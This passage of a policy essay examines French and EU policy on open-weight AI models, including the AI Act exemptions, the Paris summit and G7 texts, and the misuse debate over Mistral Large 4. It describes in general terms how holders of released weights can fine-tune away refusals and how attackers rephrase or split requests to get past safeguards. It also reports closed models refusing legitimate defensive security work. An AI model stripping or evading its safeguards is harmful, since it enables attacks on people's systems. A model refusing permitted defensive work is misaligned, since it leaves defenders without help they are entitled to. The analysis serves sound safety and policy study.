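- keep technical documentation for the regulators;
- give information to companies that build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from the duties to prepare technical documentation and provide information to other companies. Developers based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, developers must publish the model's weights, along with information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model.

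Providers of open models must still meet the EU AI Act's copyright duties and publish a summary of their training data. The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal much about the data used to train it.

The exemption also covers fewer models than are commonly called "open". The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research, set limits based on the number of users, or require some commercial users to buy a separate licence. Mistral Large 3, released under Apache 2.0, should qualify. Devstral 2 and Medium 3.5 probably do not, because large companies have to pay for them. Large 4 may not qualify either, because its licence bans selling hosting.

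The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models to the category. Developers of all these models must assess and reduce the risks they could pose across the EU, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and tampering, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

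The law treats open models like closed ones here because publishing the weights does nothing to reduce a dangerous capability. Publication does give regulators and customers part of what the documentation would contain, so legislators can require less paperwork from developers who release their weights. They also noted in the preamble that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release.

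Outsiders cannot always tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for every fragment of text. Mistral Large 3 uses 41 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold at roughly 41 trillion fragments. Mistral has not disclosed how much text it trained the model on.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* contrasts these enforceable rules with the codes of conduct that the three governments wanted. Part of their idea survives in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply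 and which Mistral has signed.

### The Paris summit of February 2025

Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI meetings at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which focused on AI's most serious dangers. Macron decided to hold a later one in Paris with a wider agenda. France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It followed a week of events that included a scientific conference and a cultural weekend, according to France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*.

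The signed statement, published in full by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains one direct reference to open models. Its signatories based their work on three principles: science, policy standards and "solutions - focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". That final condition leaves each government free to restrict such models. The priorities include avoiding market concentration and ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", though the meaning of "open" is unclear here. The statement does not commit any signatory to releasing, funding or buying an open model.

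The published list of signatories has 58 countries, including China, India and Germany, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* puts the number of countries at 61. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against too much regulation.

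Money for openness came through Current AI, a foundation for AI "public goods" (Kahn, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, 2025). It started with $400 million from the French government, other governments, philanthropies and companies, including Google and Salesforce, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Some reports mistakenly credited the whole sum to France. The founders hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years.

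Openness is one of Current AI's three areas of funding, alongside data and accountability. MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* defines it as promoting open standards and tools that keep AI accessible and adaptable. Current AI planned to invest in open-source tools and infrastructure and to widen access to good datasets. This is close to the AI Commission's Recommendation 4, which called for international support for open AI. Current AI is therefore the clearest case of France funding open AI abroad, though it did so with many partners.

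France had much less to do with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which also launched at the summit. ROOST began at Columbia University in New York and is supported by the American companies Discord, OpenAI and Roblox. It builds free, open-source software that helps online platforms detect and report images of child sexual abuse, and has no bearing on whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models.

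Barrot, by then foreign minister, went furthest of the summit's speakers. He said that the EU's Digital Markets Act, its law against abuses by the largest platforms, might not be enough to deal with competition problems in AI, and that open source could be the only answer, according to *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues* (Hersey, 2025). Macron did not mention open models when he closed the first day. In the official transcript, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he celebrated €109 billion of private investment, promised simpler rules and said, "I do urge the European players to buy European." He also praised Peugeot and Citroën for signing an agreement with Mistral.

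Supporters of open source welcomed the change of tone. Mitchell Baker, who chaired the Mozilla Foundation, told Computer Weekly that people at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a risk, but that in Paris there was "growing recognition" that openness was essential to safety.

Many researchers concerned with AI's dangers were displeased with the Paris summit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called it a "missed opportunity", and the physicist Max Tegmark voiced similar concerns. Before the leaders met, the French newsletter cafetech had warned in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, based on a leaked draft, that the final declaration could be a significant step back from Bletchley, where governments had acknowledged serious risks.

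Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had explained the wider agenda to deputies on 5 February. According to the record of the Assemblée nationale, the aim was to let everyone understand AI better and find their way in a future that it increasingly shapes. The organisers could also cite the first International AI Safety Report, which experts had published on 29 January and which was on the summit's agenda. In the statement, the signatories praised the earlier summits and wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety".

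The critics were right about the text, though. The signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made at the earlier summits, and add no new ones. In their paragraph on safety, they name only one risk, which is to the integrity of information. A government could endorse the passage on open models without taking a position on how people might use the weights.

### New Delhi and the G7 text of 2026

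India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Macron spoke at the opening, and one of the seven working groups dealt with "democratising AI resources", a subject close to the French argument for openness. But India set the agenda, so the summit is a poor test of French policy. France's G7 presidency is a better test because France, as host, chooses which subjects to push.

On 29 May 2026, in Paris, the G7's digital ministers approved a *Vision on AI openness*, described as a "non-binding reference" (G7, 2026). It came out of three months of work with the Open Source Initiative (2026), the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The French presidency's summary, reposted by the Open Source Initiative, presents the text as a way to prevent abuses and encourage collaboration. One such abuse is "open washing", or advertising a model as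 more open than it is.

The ministers agreed that openness is a spectrum and that anyone who calls a model "open" should state which parts are available and on what terms. They proposed four labels, all for models released free of charge. They named no models, so the French examples below are based on the definitions.

| G7 label | What the developer releases | French examples |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code for running and training the model, and all training data, under an open-source licence | Lucie comes closest |
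| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data that the developer cannot share for legal or technical reasons | No Mistral model |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence | Mistral Large 3 |
| Weights Available AI | The same, under a licence that restricts use | BLOOM, Devstral 2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Mistral Large 4 |

"Open Weights AI" is narrower here than the everyday term "open-weight". At the bottom of the scale, BLOOM's licence gives it a lower label than Large 3, even though BLOOM is better documented. That order makes sense for someone who wants to build a product, but it is the wrong way round for someone who wants to inspect a model.

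The *Vision* is nonetheless a diplomatic success for France. Ministers from the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, accepted a G7 text that says openness brings innovation, value for money and "strategic digital autonomy". It also shows that France kept openness on its agenda and made it more precise than in Paris in 2025, when open models received half a sentence.

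However, it commits nobody to act. In a wider declaration issued the same day, the G7 ministers supported AI openness mainly as a way to help small companies adopt the technology. They also asked for transparency, fairness and accountability in how governments buy AI, but expressed no preference for open models. France had no such preference in its own purchases either.

The ministers were more cautious about risk than the signatories in Paris had been. In the *Vision*, they wrote that governments should weigh openness against security flaws and "dual-use concerns", meaning that the same model can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes. But they also called for more work on the risks of AI "that is not fully open", such as malicious use. This distinction is strange because anyone who can download a model's weights can misuse them, whether or not the developer has also published the training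 data. In the declaration, the ministers named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons as possible misuses of AI, but they did so under a separate heading and didn't mention published weights there.

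## The objection that open weights spread dangerous capabilities

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, including people who want to break into computers or flood social networks with propaganda. Critics of open models call this proliferation, meaning that dangerous capabilities spread to many actors and neither the developer nor any government can control them. The AI Commission considered this objection in 2024 and rejected it in a discussion of no more than a page.

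### The Commission's argument and its sources

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission granted that openness reduces control over the technology and makes malicious use more likely. But it asked whether open models are any worse than closed ones, and pointed out that people can get around the safeguards on closed models too.

It found no evidence that open models are more dangerous than closed ones for biological weapons or cyberattacks. It wrote that a model can explain virology but does not seem to help anyone produce a biological weapon more than a search engine would. It accepted that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create non-consensual images. But models that could do both were already widely available online, so it argued that restricting open models would not reduce the risk. It therefore concluded that open models add no significant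 risk, though it called for spending on countermeasures such as cybersecurity for both open and closed models.

For biology, the Commission relied on an experiment at the American research institute RAND that Mouton, Lucas and Guest described in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). Twelve small teams planned a biological attack in a fictional scenario. Some had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts graded the plans for feasibility and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

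This supports the comparison with a search engine, but only for planning an attack, because nobody in the experiment tried to produce anything. The researchers also didn't compare open models with closed ones, and with twelve teams they could have missed a modest effect.

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) uses a mathematical model to compare a propagandist's costs when people write every post themselves and when they check and correct a language model's drafts. The second method saved up to 70% if the language model was highly reliable. That figure is an upper limit, covers only the writing, and applies to closed models as much as to open ones.

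Musser also asked whether a developer could deter propagandists by monitoring its customers. Monitoring raised the propagandists' costs, but by much less once they could switch to an open model. The Commission left out this specific drawback of openness.

### The counter-report

Maxime Fournes of Pause IA, a French group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, led a counter-report on the Commission's work. It makes four points about misuse:

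- nobody can recall weights after their release;
- people who hold the weights can remove the safeguards;
- the Commission gave no source for its claim about cyberattacks;
- a finding about the models of 2023 tells us nothing about later ones.

The complaint about the missing source is correct. The Commission covered biology and cyberattacks in one sentence and then cited the RAND experiment, which had nothing to do with hacking.

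Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, usually late in training, after it has acquired its knowledge. Someone who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and it keeps most of that knowledge. The Commission was right that people also trick closed models into answering. But the developer of a closed model can see the attempts, close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once, and nobody can do any of this with an open model.

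A company can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, but if it keeps them private, it can still release them later if the model turns out to be harmless. This is a reason for caution when a model's abilities are uncertain, but not for keeping every model closed, since many are plainly too weak to do much harm.

Fournes's last point is a little overstated. Old experiments provide some evidence about which steps of an attack are hard, though they can't show that a much more capable model is safe.

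### Marginal risk

Both sides are arguing about marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing a model adds, given what people can already do with closed models, search engines and models already released. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose that analysts assess it by naming a specific threat, describing the existing risk and defences, and then showing what the open model changes. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to say how much risk open models add.

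The Commission concluded from a similar lack of evidence that there is no significant additional risk, but this does not follow, particularly when few people have looked for such evidence.

The argument that the capabilities are "already available" is sound for a model that can do no more than others already online. Withholding such a model would deprive honest users and barely hinder malicious ones. But the argument does not cover the next model, which may do things that no public model can. Once somebody publishes that model, its capabilities are also already available, and the one after it will look like another small step. A series of releases can therefore add up to a large increase in risk even if each one seemed to add little to what was already public.

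An open model can also add risk when far more capable closed models exist, because a closed model may refuse a dangerous request, or its developer may notice what the customer is doing.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on biology has moved in both directions since the RAND experiment. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025. They did so because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, which few developers would have said about a model from 2023.

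*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Those with access to language models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series than those with only the internet. Lack of practical skill still seems to be an obstacle for novices, at least with models from mid-2025.

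The same International AI Safety Report supports Fournes on the facts about open weights. It says that developers cannot recall them, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them without being monitored. It also says that open models have large benefits for research and for people with few resources.

The Commission's position on cyberattacks has held up less well. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. Open models are therefore contributing to real attacks, but attackers also use resold access, and it is unclear how many attacks depended on each. The agency added that the attacks were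 faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

The Commission compared what open and closed models can do but paid little attention to the cost of running them many times. An attacker doesn't need a new technique if a model is cheap enough to run against thousands of targets.

A Chinese release in October 2026 illustrates the problem with arguing that a new open model is harmless because an older one is already available. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, which was already public, had scored 33%. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement, and the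 released model kept the rest.

Moonshot's decision is also slight evidence that developers of open models can do something about misuse. The company accepted a lower score on a test that customers care about. But much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks, so a developer can't remove it all and still sell a good coding model.

### The defenders' case

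Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them at least as much as attackers do. Security teams often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and closed models tend to refuse to help because this looks just like an attack.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. When Hugging Face's team tried to respond in July 2026 with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, they refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The US cut-off of Fable that June lasted nearly three weeks, and a hospital or bank that relies on such a model for its defence could lose it during an incident. A local copy of an open model also lets a security team keep details of its organisation's weaknesses on its own machines.

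There is a good argument for giving defenders access to these capabilities, but a developer can do that without publishing the weights. It can loosen the restrictions for customers it has checked, or sell them a private copy. However, somebody then decides who counts as a defender. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software may never be approved, and a foreign government may be able to cut off a French company's access.

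A report from the École normale supérieure (ENS), a leading French university, criticises the idea that secrecy is safer. Security engineers have long argued that software and encryption are safer when outsiders can examine them, because flaws are found sooner and designers can't rely on them going unnoticed. Open weights help in this way because researchers can study how a model's safeguards fail without asking the developer.

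The analogy with open-source software is weaker for misuse. When somebody finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers publish a correction and honest users install it. But if a published model turns out to be good at planning attacks, no correction will reach the copy an attacker has already downloaded.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral announced its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion weights and uses 49 billion at a time, or 52 billion counting the input and output layers. According to Cornelißen, it accepts text and images and can process a million tokens (fragments of text) at once. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

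Running Mistral's Large 4 requires eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. A compressed version needs four, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). A hobbyist's desktop couldn't run either version, but a criminal group could rent machines that can.

Large 4 is strong for an open model but well behind the best closed ones. Cornelißen reports that it scores 26 points on a general index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, compared with 32 for the Chinese open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

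Mistral promotes Large 4 mainly for coding and cyber defence. Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, called it "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding", according to Nolan. Mistral's published figures don't quite support this. On Artificial Analysis's index of finding, reproducing and repairing security flaws, Large 4 scores 51%, behind two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). It does better on one test within the index, where it ties with MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 79%. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) found that outside tests backed the company's claims about cybersecurity but exposed gaps in the model's programming ability.

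These results make the Commission's argument fairly convincing for this model. An attacker who wanted an open model for hacking already had at least two that scored higher, and those would have stayed available even if Mistral had withheld its own. But the argument works only because Mistral is behind. French governments want the company to catch up, and if it ever publishes the most capable open model in the world, the argument that the capability was already available will no longer hold.

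Large 4 does add something in one comparison. When Mistral introduced the model, it boasted that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on a test of reproducing a real vulnerability and then repairing it, because they refuse the task. Large 4 performs it. Hugging Face's team needed this capability in July, but an attacker also needs to reproduce vulnerabilities, and the model receives the same request from both.

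Mistral's licence does little about this, because its terms protect the company's sales and a criminal would ignore them anyway. It restricts selling model hosting, which covers any company that gives outsiders, directly or through an affiliate, access to the model with substantial control over the inputs, settings or training data. Products with the model built into a fixed function are exempt, though Cornelißen finds the boundary vague for products in which customers can type more or less what they like.

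### What the 96.6% refusal rate can show

Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The preview had scored 95%. Mistral measured 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A company that offers Mistral's Large 4 to its customers without modifying it can expect the model to refuse most openly malicious requests. But about one in thirty of the test requests succeeded, and a patient attacker can rephrase a request or split it into parts that each look innocent. The test sets are also public, so a high score may partly reflect the model's exposure to similar questions.

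Once others hold the weights, the figure describes only unaltered copies. It does not measure how much work it takes to remove the refusals or what the model can do afterwards, both of which one would want to know before publishing. Mistral itself showed that refusals and abilities are separable when it gave selected testers the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities" during the preview.

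According to Cornelißen, Mistral also acknowledged after the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and promised to tighten its safeguards in the coming months. People who run their own copy get the tighter safeguards only if they install a new version, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

### Whether the French state tested it

France's evaluation institute, INESIA, could have examined the model. It brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the digital regulation centre PEReN and the national testing laboratory LNE. LNE (2025) reports that it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems.

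It is unclear whether INESIA assessed Large 4. Mistral wrote in October that it was testing the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and "state authorities", but it did not name the authorities or their country. Stanciuc notes that the company described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. French officials may well have been among them, and a state might have good reasons to keep detailed findings about hacking private. But the public can't tell whether anyone outside Mistral judged the weights safe to publish or had the power to delay their release. The AI Act would require Mistral to do its own assessment of systemic risks if the model is classed as posing them.

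### Between publishing and withholding

A developer can release a model in stages instead of publishing everything on the first day or never publishing it. It first gives access to a few testers or through an API, watches for misuse, and publishes the weights later. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the largest in November.

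Mistral's 23 days between preview and publication were a short version of the same thing, with two weaknesses. The company announced at the start that it would release the weights by the end of the month, and testing can't do much good if the results can't change the release date. Mistral also kept training the model in the meantime. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%, so testers of the preview examined a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral published.

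Testing an open-weight model before release is more informative if testers assume that malicious users will modify it. To test for this, OpenAI trained a version of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking before releasing them in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, and that it added at most a little to the biology capabilities of existing open models. Such comparisons measure marginal risk directly, unlike refusal rates, but OpenAI was evaluating its own model.

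Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, can also be harder to undo after the weights are published than training a model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that small models trained without material related to biological weapons resisted considerable efforts to teach it back to them. Filtering works better for biology than for hacking, because dangerous biology texts are easier to separate from useful ones.

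All of these measures have drawbacks. A delay keeps the newest models from universities and small companies while large customers use them by private arrangement. The AI Commission wanted openness to prevent this kind of concentration. Delaying only the most capable models, and only by a few months, would limit the problem, and older or weaker models would need no delay. INESIA could test the final weights of the most capable models, with the refusals trained away, before the developer commits to a publication date.
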